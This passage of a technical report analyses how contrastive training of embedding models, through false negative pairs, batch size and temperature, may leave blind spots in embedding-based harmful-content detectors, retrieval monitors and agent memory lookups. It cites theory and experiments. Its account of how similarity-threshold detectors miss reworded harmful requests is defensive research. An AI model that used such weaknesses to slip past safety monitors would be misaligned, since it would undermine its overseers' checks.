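# How contrastive training errors affect embedding-based safety classifiers and memory retrieval

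## How contrastive training works and where safety systems use its embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. An embedding model produces this list from a sentence or document, and other programs compare texts by comparing their embeddings. Many search engines work this way, as do some systems that decide whether a message is harmful and some that choose which old note an AI agent should see before it acts.

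Developers train most embedding models with contrastive learning. They take pairs of texts that belong together and adjust the model to move each pair's embeddings closer together and push other texts away. Training sometimes pushes apart texts that mean nearly the same thing. Which texts the model compares depends on batch composition, meaning how many examples a training batch holds and which sources, tasks and topics they come from. These two features of training may leave safety systems with blind spots, which are kinds of input on which a system fails far more often than its average score suggests.

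### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. For embeddings *u* and *v*,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where the top is the sum of the products of matching numbers and the bottom multiplies the two lengths. Suppose three texts have embeddings of only two numbers each: (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three have length 5. The first two have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so a system would treat them as close. The first and third have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings are longer. The small model that Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, use to screen prompts returns 384 numbers per text, and the largest model that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3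 Embedding*, released at Alibaba returns 4,096.

The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different embedding models. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) measured the average similarity between randomly paired prompts and found 0.092 for SBERT-all and 0.721 for ST5-Base. A score of 0.75 is therefore a strong match under SBERT-all but close to the random-pair average under ST5-Base. To correct for this, the paper subtracts the random-pair average from each score and divides by one minus that average, which turns a raw 0.8 into about 0.78 for SBERT-all and 0.28 for ST5-Base.

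### One training step

The pairs mostly come from texts that people had already paired for other reasons. To train the E5 models, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022, *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*) collected Reddit posts with their comments, Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers, and titles of scientific papers with their abstracts. They began with about 1.3 billion pairs and kept about 270 million after filtering. The data doesn't label which texts don't match, so training treats the other texts in the same batch as non-matches.

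Take a batch of three pairs from a help desk:

1. "How do I reset my password?" with an answer that explains the reset link.
2. "I'm locked out and can't remember my login" with an answer that points to the "forgot password" button.
3. "When does the pool open?" with the opening hours.

The model embeds all six texts, and the training program fills in a table of cosine similarities between every question and every answer. The values here are invented.

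| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Question 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Question 3 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

In each row, the question is the anchor, the text that the model is training on. Its own answer, on the diagonal, is the positive, and the other answers in the row are negatives. These are called in-batch negatives. They need no extra embedding because they are the other examples' positives, which the program has already embedded. In a batch of *B* pairs, each anchor gets *B* − 1 in-batch negatives (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026).

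The program then computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The standard one is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. It treats each row as a multiple-choice question whose right answer is the positive:

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q_i,d_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{d\in C_i}\exp\big(s(q_i,d)/\tau\big)}$$

- *qᵢ* is the *i*-th anchor and *dᵢ* is its positive.
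- *s* is the similarity between two embeddings, usually the cosine.
- *Cᵢ* is the set of candidates for anchor *i*: the positive and all its negatives.
- *d* stands for each candidate in turn.
- *τ* (tau) is the temperature, a positive number that decides how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives.
- *Lᵢ* is the loss for anchor *i*. The loss for the batch is the average over its *B* anchors.

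The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For question 1, with *τ* = 0.05, it is 0.73, so the loss is about 0.31. Nearly all of the remaining 0.27 falls on answer 2. Answer 3, the pool hours, gets less than one part in a million. The program then changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, which pulls question 1 toward answer 1 and pushes it away from answer 2. Answer 3 hardly affects this change. Developers often set the temperature lower than 0.05. Wang and colleagues use 0.01, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which describes a family of general-purpose embedding models, uses 0.02.

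Many recipes add hard negatives, texts that closely resemble the anchor or its positive and are hard to tell from a match. A developer might find them by running a keyword search for the anchor and taking highly ranked passages that nobody has labelled as correct. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports a fairly typical mix, with batches of 2,048 pairs and three hard negatives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares published results on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right passage ranks nearer the top. Random in-batch negatives gave 0.261. Adding hard negatives from a keyword search raised the score to 0.299, and letting the model search for its own hard negatives during training raised it to 0.330.

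### False negative pairs

In the help-desk batch, two users asked the same question in different words, so answer 2 would also have served the first user. The loss still counted it as a wrong choice for question 1 because it was paired with the other user's question. Question 1 and answer 2 form a *false negative pair*, meaning a training pair that counts as a negative although the two texts match in the sense that the later task needs.

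The term "false negative pair" is easy to confuse with "false negative," which people who build detectors use for harmful content that gets through. This report calls that error, which a finished system makes after training, a *missed detection*. Whether false negative pairs lead to missed detections is in dispute.

Larger batches make these pairs more likely. If one answer in a thousand would also suit a given question, a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains, on average, about two such answers besides the question's own. Shah and colleagues expect the same problem in narrow domains, where the texts all cover the same few subjects. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), which describes a model for online shops, calls these pairs a systematic bias of large-batch training. That is a stronger claim than calling them noise, because noise averages out over many training steps while a bias keeps pushing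 the model in the same direction.

Batch composition can make false negatives certain. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers filled each batch from a single task. In a task with three classes, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, a third of the in-batch negatives belonged to the anchor's own class, so every step trained the model to treat two positive reviews as dissimilar. Hard negatives carry a related risk because a search for passages that closely resemble a match also returns real matches. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from the developers of RocketQA, a search model, that 70% of top-ranked but unlabelled passages were correct.

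Several training recipes include a mask, a rule that drops suspected false negatives from the loss. Zhang and colleagues drop a negative if it is identical to the positive or if its similarity exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1. In the help-desk batch, that rule would have kept answer 2, which scored 0.75 against the positive's 0.80. The mask in *RzenEmbed* (2025) instead drops a negative if its similarity to the positive exceeds a set threshold. The *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes a mask for data with class labels, which removes any in-batch negative that has the same label as the anchor. *Giga-Embeddings* masks suspected false negatives in the first stage of training. Its later stages use no in-batch negatives and give each anchor a fixed group of eight candidates. A model can therefore train with InfoNCE without encountering many false negatives.

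### Where safety systems use embeddings

An embedding-based detector is a harmful-content classifier or nearest-example lookup whose input is an embedding. The classifier version is the simpler of the two to build. Developers leave the embedding model frozen, meaning unchanged, and train only a small program on top of it. The attraction is speed, since asking a large language model to judge every prompt takes much longer. One of the seven classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tried is logistic regression, which computes

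$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where *x* is the prompt's embedding, *w* is a list of 384 learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and *p* is the estimated probability of harm. By default the system blocks the prompt when *p* reaches 0.25.

This classifier never compares two texts with each other, so a distorted distance between them need not reduce its accuracy. Two harmful requests can lie far apart and still fall on the same side of its decision boundary. The classifier does fail if training has erased the difference between harmful and harmless texts from the embedding, because no choice of weights can recover that difference.

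A lookup depends on distance much more directly. Kim and colleagues describe the basic design, in which the system stores the embeddings of known unsafe prompts, compares each new prompt with them, and blocks it if its similarity to a stored one exceeds a threshold. A harmful request in unfamiliar words can fall just below the threshold for every stored example, and the system then misses it. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a lookup in production at TikTok. When a harmful trend appears, moderators or an algorithm choose a few "seed" videos, and the system acts on new uploads that are close enough to a seed. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the verdict is a vote among the labels of the nearest stored cases, and each case has its own similarity threshold for being counted.

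Agent memory retrieval uses the same arithmetic to find which of an AI agent's stored notes are most similar to its present input. In the usual procedure, described in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the system embeds the input, computes its cosine similarity to every stored note, and adds the text of the *k* highest-scoring notes ("top-*k*") to what the language model reads. *CALMem* (2026), a memory system for chat assistants, discards notes scoring below 0.4 and returns at most five. Whether the agent sees a note therefore depends mostly on the note's rank. If training lowered every similarity by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, though more notes could fall below the 0.4 cut-off. If it lowered the similarity of one useful note, that note might drop to sixth place and the agent would not see it.

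*RecMem* (2026) calls this design the prevalent paradigm. The embedding model is often off-the-shelf. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), the memory system A-Mem uses the small public model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and LangMem uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The memory systems inherit the effects of their embedding models' training.

Other designs are partly or fully protected from embedding errors. Some systems combine embeddings with keyword matching, and the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also lists searches that follow links in a graph. CALMem keeps a separate store for stable facts, such as a user's preferred programming language, so that the assistant can find them regardless of semantic distance. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent platform OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that the agent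 reads directly. Embedding errors can't affect memory retrieval in an agent that doesn't use embeddings to look things up.

A *retrieval monitor* is a safety check that looks up the stored items nearest to an input, or inspects what such a lookup returns. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that does the lookup itself. The guard stores descriptions of attack strategies, each paired with a description of harmless requests that resemble the attack, and fetches the nearest ones by cosine similarity. A language model then discards those that do not apply to the prompt before the guard decides. This step can remove wrong matches but cannot recover a description that the lookup missed.

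Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor predicts whether an office assistant's answer will be unsafe before the assistant gives it. The monitor examines the request, the notes retrieved from memory, and details such as the notes' similarity scores and ages. If it predicts an unsafe answer, the system can remove notes or answer without memory. The monitor cannot directly examine a relevant warning that was not retrieved.

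### "Similar" has several meanings

"How do I kill a Python process" and "how do I kill a person" share most of their words, but the first only asks how to stop a computer program, so a detector must keep them apart. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test set around contrasts of this sort, changing as few words as possible to turn a safe prompt into an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which two questions share few words but both ask for help in hurting somebody. One asks how best to bully a person, and the other asks for a sarcastic remark that will wound. A detector that stores one of these questions should recognise the other.

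For search, the two questions in the bullying pair have different answers, so training should push the first question away from the answer to the second. A pair can therefore be a false negative for one task and a useful negative for another. The developers of a search model might check every pair in their data, find no errors by their own standard, and still produce an embedding that spreads harmful requests apart by topic. A mask that removes search errors would not prevent this either.

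"Similar" has its own meaning in agent memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical office assistant that stores notes on one diabetic patient and later retrieves them while answering another. The notes matched because both patients had the same illness, but the task needed notes about the same person. At TikTok, Liang and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing the training. They judged that looking alike was not enough, so they used moderators' risk labels to decide which videos count as positives for each other. Training then moves videos with the same label together and lookalikes with different labels apart. TikTok could do this with its 230 million labelled videos, but most builders of detectors and agent memories take a general model and accept the definition of similarity it was trained with.

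The two "kill" sentences also show how batch composition could matter even without false negative pairs. If both sentences appear in the same batch and the loss pushes their embeddings apart, a detector can distinguish them more easily. But if one batch holds only programming questions and the next only questions about crime, the loss never compares the two sentences directly, and the model has to learn the difference some other way.

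### The chain of claims

The argument that contrastive training harms safety systems consists of three claims, each of which needs the one before it.

1. Training contains pairs that are false negatives for the safety task, or batches in which texts that the safety task must tell apart seldom meet.
2. The embedding changes as a result. The mismatched texts end up farther apart, or the confusable ones closer together, than they would have under different training.
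3. The safety system then fails on identifiable inputs, and these are the inputs that the first two claims single out.

Any step in this chain can fail. Masks may have removed the pairs, or the other pairs in the data, which greatly outnumber them, may correct the embeddings. A classifier may compensate for a distorted distance, and a lookup that returns five notes may still include the right one. The third claim also requires more than showing that a detector misses some cases, since every detector does. Misses would be good evidence about training if they clustered on the kinds of rewordings that training had pushed apart, but not if they were scattered at random.

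Different kinds of study support different claims in the chain. Researchers can derive the second claim from the first theoretically, under assumptions about the data and the model. A controlled training experiment, in which researchers change only the pairs or the batches, can show that the change caused a difference in the embedding, and in the safety system if they measure that too. Tests of finished systems can find the failures described in the third claim but not their cause, since a model may confuse two sentences because of its size, its data or the words they share. For some products, even the first claim cannot be established. *From Recall to Forgetting* lists three memory services, Mem-0, MemoBase and MemoryOS, whose providers manage the embedding model themselves, so developers who use them do not control which model it is.

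## What theory predicts for similar pairs and rare topics

We can partly work out whether false negative pairs change an embedding with calculus. The derivative of the InfoNCE loss gives the push on every negative in a batch, which determines what happens in one training step. It is harder to work out where a model ends up after many thousands of steps, and theorists disagree about it, largely because they make different assumptions about what counts as a match.

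### The push on one negative

Write *s₊* for the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, *sⱼ* for the similarity between the anchor and candidate *j*, and *Pⱼ* for the probability that the model gives to candidate *j*. In this notation, the InfoNCE loss for one anchor is

$$L=-\frac{s_+}{\tau}+\log\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)$$

and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{P_j}{\tau}\ \text{ for a negative},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1-P_+}{\tau}\ \text{ for the positive}$$

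Each training step pushes a negative away in proportion to its softmax probability *Pⱼ* divided by the temperature. Wang and Liu (2020) derive both expressions in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* and point out that the size of the pull on the positive equals the total size of the pushes on the negatives.

In an example batch of 128 pairs, one anchor has a similarity of 0.80 to its positive. One of its 127 negatives also matches the anchor, with a similarity of 0.75, so it is a false negative. The other 126 are unrelated texts with a similarity of 0.20.

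| | Temperature 0.05 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the near match | 5.38 | 0.045 |
| Push on the 126 random negatives together | 0.011 | 1.90 |
| Near match compared with all the others | 475 times as much | 1/42 as much |

At 0.05 the false negative pair accounts for practically the whole training signal from this anchor. At 0.5 it hardly matters.

One might expect still lower temperatures to make things worse, but they don't always. At 0.01, the setting of the E5 models, the push on the near match drops to 0.67, because the positive already leads by five times the temperature. Had the near match scored 0.85, ahead of the positive, the push would be about 99. Wang and Liu's limiting case explains the pattern. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss approaches

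$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max}-s_+,\,0)$$

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the similarity of the closest negative. This is zero as soon as the positive outranks every negative. A low temperature therefore pushes a near match hard until it falls slightly behind the positive, and then mostly leaves it alone. A memory lookup that returns five notes would probably still return it.

The anchor itself may also move less than these numbers suggest. Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020), in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, write out the derivative for the anchor's embedding *q*:

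$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big((1-P_+)\,d_+-\sum_{j}P_j\,d_j\Big)$$

Here *d₊* is the positive's embedding and the sum runs over the negatives. In the example at 0.05, almost all the negative weight is on the near match, so the anchor moves along the difference between its own answer and the near match. If those two embeddings are almost the same, the difference is short and the anchor barely moves. The loss also pushes the near match away from the anchor, but in another row of the batch the near match is the positive, and the loss pulls it toward its own question. If that question is a paraphrase of the anchor, the pull undoes much of the push.

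### The score that minimises the loss

What would the model learn if training went on until the loss could fall no further? Suppose that one candidate comes from the texts that occur with anchor *q* and the rest come at random from all texts. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given candidate is the true partner is proportional to *p*(*d*|*q*)/*p*(*d*), its frequency alongside *q* divided by its frequency overall. The softmax reproduces these chances when

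$$\frac{s(q,d)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(d\mid q)}{p(d)}+c(q)$$

The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two texts, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If an answer appears in one of every 10,000 pairs overall but in one of every ten pairs with a particular question, the ratio is 1,000 and the pointwise mutual information is about 6.9. The term *c*(*q*) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their order. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* derived this optimum along with the loss, and noted that the optimum does not depend on the number of negatives. *Madeleine* (Shi, 2026) builds a memory retriever on the same result.

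Random negatives do not bias the target, because the denominator *p*(*d*) already accounts for how often each text appears by chance. This complicates the idea of a false negative pair. In the help-desk example, suppose that people who have forgotten their password get the reset-link answer and the "forgot password" answer equally often. Both answers then have the same pointwise mutual information with the question, so they get equal scores at the optimum. Some batches push the question away from one of the answers, and others pull it back. The pair is "false" only by the standard of a later task, which was not reflected in how the texts were originally paired.

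The argument depends on where the negatives come from. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version, in which the denominator is the distribution that supplies the negatives. With hard negatives, true matches that the search for negatives often returns have a large denominator and therefore a lower score, so the bias does occur in this case. When each batch comes from a single source, texts from different sources never appear as negatives for each other, so the optimum does not determine how similar they should be.

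In a finite dataset, a real question seldom occurs twice in the same words. In the help-desk data, question 1 occurs once with its own answer and never with the other answer. A model that memorised the data would therefore push question 1 as far from the other answer as it could. The balancing pull affects question 1 only if the model treats the two users' questions as nearly the same input.

The term *c*(*q*) drops out of any ranking, but it can affect a detector that blocks prompts above a fixed similarity to a stored example. Such a detector compares scores across different anchors, and *c*(*q*) can differ from one prompt to the next. Ryu and colleagues remove the term by adding a "none of the candidates is the true partner" option to the multiple-choice question. This improved their estimates of mutual information but not the performance of the resulting embeddings on later tasks.

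### Collisions within a class

Most theory about false negative pairs starts from classes instead. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that every text comes from a *latent class*, a category that the training data does not record. To make a training example, one picks a class at random, draws the anchor and the positive independently from it, and draws the negative from all the data. A *collision* occurs when the negative happens to come from the anchor's class. If this has probability *κ* (kappa), the average loss splits into two parts:

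$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{same}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{different}}$$

When all three texts come from one class, nothing distinguishes the positive from the negative, and the average loss cannot fall below that of a coin toss. How far it rises above that floor depends on how widely the class is spread out in the embedding. Arora and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss of a simple classifier that later uses the embedding:

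$$L_{\text{classifier}}\le L_{\text{different}}+\beta\,s+\text{sampling error}$$

where *s* measures the spread within classes and *β* grows with the frequency of collisions. With *k* negatives and *C* equally common classes, *β* is roughly proportional to *k*/*C* as long as *k* is much smaller than *C*.

If anything, this result suggests that collisions favour embeddings that bunch each class tightly, because collisions penalise spread. This does damage when the tightest embedding is not the most accurate one. Arora and colleagues give an example with two classes and two available embeddings. One embedding separates the classes perfectly but spreads each of them widely, while the other puts every text at the same point. Training picks the second, which cannot distinguish the classes at all. For a detector, the analogous failure would be to merge a harmful class with a harmless neighbour,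 rather than to let paraphrases of a harmful request drift apart.

### Subtracting the collisions

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, devised a loss that corrects for collisions without using labels. If a share *ρ* (rho) of all texts belongs to the anchor's class, random negatives are a mixture of *ρ* parts same-class text and 1 − *ρ* parts other text. The positive is a sample of the same-class part, so it can stand in for that part in a subtraction. With one positive and *k* negatives, the corrected loss is

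$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+k\,g},\qquad g=\max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\rho}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j/\tau}-\rho\,e^{s_+/\tau}\Big),\ e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

The floor *e*^(−1/τ) is the smallest value that a cosine allows, and it keeps the logarithm defined.

The correction adjusts the combined weight of the negatives without identifying which one collided, and its strength depends heavily on the temperature. In the batch of 128, with *ρ* = 0.01 and a temperature of 0.5, it lowers the combined weight by about 2%. At a temperature of 0.05, it subtracts more than the whole combined weight, so the weight is set to its floor and the anchor contributes almost nothing to training. Chuang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 in their main image experiments. They also tried the loss on sentences, where *ρ* = 0.01 raised accuracy on four of six classification tasks and lowered it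 on two. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.9% on product reviews and fell from 76.8% to 76.2% on movie reviews.

The theory assumes that all classes are about equally common, and the loss uses one value of *ρ*, the assumed class frequency, for every class. For a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data, a *ρ* of 0.01 makes the loss subtract ten times too much. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) uses each class's own frequency instead, which helps only if somebody can estimate that frequency.

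A line of algebra connects this correction to the optimum above. Let *R* be how much more common a candidate is in the anchor's class than outside it. With collisions in the data, the optimal score follows the ratio

$$\frac{R}{\rho R+1-\rho}$$

and without them it follows *R*. The first expression rises whenever *R* does, so both put the candidates in the same order. Collisions compress the top of the scale, where the ratio cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, but they do not reorder anything. Any improvement in ranking from the corrected loss must therefore come from the ways in which real training falls short of the optimum.

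### Whether more negatives hurt

More negatives mean more collisions. With *C* equally common classes, an anchor with *k* negatives has at least one collision with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)^k$$

*Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2021) weighs this against the need to cover enough classes. With too few negatives, most classes are absent from any one comparison, so the model can confuse them without being penalized. The paper's upper limit on the classifier's loss contains a multiplier that is smallest when the number of negatives, *k*, is about equal to the number of classes, *C*.

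They tested the idea with a simple model that averaged word vectors, trained on sentences from up to 3,029 Wikipedia articles. The later task was to identify which article a sentence came from. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives and declined slowly beyond the best number, which was higher when there were more articles. They then removed the collisions, which are negatives from the same article as the anchor. With 200 articles and 1,000 negatives, more than 99% of anchors would have had at least one collision, and the average anchor about five, yet removing them all improved accuracy by only 1.5%. Their image experiments showed no consistent pattern.

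Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, argue that the loss doesn't necessarily rise when its upper limit does. They show that if the classes don't overlap, the best possible embedding puts all the texts of a class at a single point, however many collisions occur. If the *C* classes are also equally common, the points lie at equal angles to each other, with a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1) between any two classes, whatever the number of negatives *k*. They add that the earlier counterexamples sometimes use embeddings of unequal length, which models trained on cosine similarity rule out. In their own test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose steadily as the number of negatives increased from one to 512.

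The two papers are compatible. Awasthi and colleagues show that collisions do no harm in principle if the model can represent the best embedding, training finds it, there is enough data, and positives are drawn from the whole class. Ash and colleagues measured a small harm in a small text model, where some of those conditions presumably failed. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, had already noted that the predicted harm did not match experience with image models, some of which used 65,536 negatives and which kept improving with more.

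Most harmful topics are rare, so the important case for safety is classes of unequal size, which the proof does not cover. Awasthi and colleagues conjecture that extra negatives do no harm in that case either. They simulated the best embedding for three to nine unequal classes, and 22 of the 28 resulting curves improved steadily with more negatives. The other six fluctuated, which they attributed to numerical imprecision. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) addresses unequal classes directly, but it also assumes a model that can place any input anywhere, subject only to a limit on the embedding's length.

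### Spreading out and staying close

The results about classes assume that any member of a class can serve as a positive for any other. Image models usually break this assumption because the positive is another crop of the same photograph, so two photographs of different dogs are only ever negatives for each other. The usual worry about false negative pairs is much better founded in this case, because the data has no positive pairs to counteract the training that pushes those photographs apart.

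Wang and Isola describe what the loss rewards in general. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss, apart from a constant, approaches the sum of two terms:

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

Here *f* is the embedding, scaled to length 1, *x* is an anchor, *x*⁺ is its positive, *x*⁻ is a random negative, and 𝔼 means an average. The first term is lowest when the embeddings of each anchor and its positive coincide, which is called *alignment*. The second is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, which is called *uniformity*. Uniformity is useful because it keeps different inputs apart. Both properties were associated with better results in the paper's experiments on images and text.

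Wang and Liu argue that if an embedding spreads all inputs evenly, related inputs that were never paired can't form clusters. They describe a dilemma in which a lower temperature increases uniformity but reduces *tolerance*, which they measure as the average similarity between inputs of the same class. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 0.07 spread the images out fairly evenly, while 0.2 left visible clusters. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) explicitly links the dilemma to false negative pairs and proposes a temperature that adapts during training.

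Wang and Liu also observe that swapping the embeddings of two training images, along with those of their positives, does not change the loss. I think this matters more for safety systems than the dilemma does.

Which unpaired inputs end up as neighbours therefore depends on the network, not just the loss. The network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

Text models fall between the two cases. A Reddit post and its comment are different texts, so positive pairs vary more than two crops of one photograph, but much less than members of a class like "requests for help in hurting somebody". Two such requests on different subjects may never be paired with the same text. How close their embeddings are then depends on which words and ideas the network already treats as alike, and on how strongly the loss pushes similar texts apart at the chosen temperature.

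### How often a rare topic meets itself

Batch size decides how often two texts on a rare topic are compared at all. If a topic makes up a share *p* of the data and batches are random, an anchor on that topic meets at least one other example on it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{B-1}$$

in a batch of *B* pairs.

| Topic's share of the data | Batch of 32 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
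| 1% | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% | 19% |

If a data set has a million pairs and a thousand of them concern one method of fraud, one pass through the data with batches of 32 compares anchors on this fraud with other examples of it about 31 times in total. With batches of 1,024, the total is about 1,023.

When an anchor shares a batch with another text on the same topic, the comparison does harm if the other text is a paraphrase, because the two form a false negative pair. It is useful if the other text asks a different question, such as how to report a fraud instead of how to commit it. Suppose that one in 20 of these comparisons is with a paraphrase. In a batch of 32, an anchor on the topic then has about a 0.2% chance of a false negative pair and a 2.9% chance of a useful comparison. In a batch of 1,024, the chances are about 5% and 62%.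 A larger batch raises both chances, but the expected numbers stay at one false negative pair for every 19 useful comparisons. Changing that ratio requires a different method, such as a mask that drops the paraphrases.

An anchor produces a much smaller gradient when its batch contains no near match. In the batch of 128 at a temperature of 0.05, replacing the near match with another random text with a similarity of 0.20 reduces the total push from the anchor from about 5.4 to 0.016, a factor of roughly 350. The model can already tell the positive from everything else in the batch, so it learns almost nothing from that anchor. Training on small random batches would therefore roughly position a rare topic away from unrelated ones, but do little to teach the model distinctions within the topic. The number of negatives doesn't change the optimum, but it evidently can change how quickly training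 approaches it.

### Why no missed-detection rate follows

Converting these results into a missed-detection rate requires knowing that the theory's classes match the detector's. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) criticises equating latent classes with observed labels and describes finer categories as more plausible, such as a specific type of car rather than cars in general. For text, a latent class might be "questions about resetting a password", and "harmful" would then cut across thousands of such classes. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends the limit of Arora and colleagues to later tasks whose classes differ from those in training. It adds an error term that grows with the distance between the two sets of class averages and is zero when they coincide. Calculating that term for a detector requires measurements on embeddings of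 real harmful texts.

The other large assumption is that the model has unlimited capacity. Cosine similarity already limits it, because it only ranges from −1 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model can rate one candidate at most *e*⁴, or about 55, times as likely as another, whereas two texts from a class that makes up 0.1% of the data need a ratio of 1,000 over chance. At a temperature of 0.05, this limit no longer matters in practice, but the network's own limits remain. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that when the embedding has too few dimensions, a solution that minimises the loss can drop features that the later task needs, because easier and irrelevant ones crowd them out. If subject matter is easy to learn and harmful intent is hard, even a classifier trained on the embedding would perform worse, though the theorem does not show that this happens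 in any particular text model.

The limits on classifier loss also apply to averages over all the data. A classifier with an average error rate of 0.1% could fail on every text about a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data. A detector's missed-detection rate also depends on its threshold and on which harmful texts it has stored, and the formulas include neither.

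## Training experiments that remove or relabel false negatives in search models

The most direct way to measure the effect of false negative pairs is to remove them from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers who build search models have done this since 2020, mostly on hard negatives, where false negatives are especially common. Few of these experiments change only the false negative pairs, because the methods that remove them usually also make the remaining negatives easier or add new positives.

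### Two experiments from 2020

MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages but, on average, only 1.1 labelled positives per question. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and estimated that 70% of such passages are correct. To filter these out, they trained a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads a question and a passage together. This is more accurate than comparing two embeddings but far too slow for searching millions of passages. They kept a passage as a hard negative only if the cross-encoder scored its relevance below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

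| Negatives in training | Score on MS MARCO (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| In-batch negatives | 32.39 |
| Negatives shared across all processors | 33.32 |
| Unfiltered hard negatives added | 26.03 |
| Filtered hard negatives added | 36.38 |

Training with unfiltered hard negatives made the model seven points worse than training with none, while filtered ones made it three points better. False negatives probably don't account for the whole ten-point gap, because the filter also discards every passage that the cross-encoder was unsure about. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the unfiltered negatives included a passage that explains the conversion, while the filtered ones included a passage about processor speeds, which is much easier to tell from an answer.

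Wischounig and colleagues report a 12% benefit from dealing with false negatives on MS MARCO, but they get this figure by comparing RocketQA with an older model, ANCE. RocketQA also had a different base model and extra training data, so the table in the RocketQA paper is better evidence.

In the cleanest experiment, Kalantidis and colleagues trained a model on photographs in 100 classes, comparing each anchor with a store of about 16,000 other images. They used the class labels as an *oracle*, a source of right answers that ordinary training lacks, to find every negative from the anchor's own class. As the model improved, more of these same-class images appeared among the 1,024 negatives closest to the anchor. This is expected, because a model that has learned what dogs look like will place dogs near other dogs. But training pushes a negative away more strongly the more similar it is to the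 anchor, so false negatives gain influence as the model improves.

Retraining without the same-class negatives, with nothing else changed, raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the finished embeddings from 78.0% to 81.8%. Ordinary supervised training reached 86.2%. If the classes are about equally common, removing only about 160 of the 16,000 negatives per anchor closed almost half the gap to supervised training. The result may overstate how much false negatives harm text models, because positive pairs of text vary more than altered copies of one photograph.

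Kalantidis and colleagues also made artificial hard negatives by mixing the embeddings of the closest real ones. About 8% of these mixtures contained at least one image from the anchor's class, so the method pushed some same-class images apart. At the end of training, slightly fewer same-class images ranked among the closest negatives than before, yet the classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.0%. Embeddings can apparently improve for a classifier even as same-class examples fall in the ranking that a nearest-example lookup would use.

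### How common false negatives are

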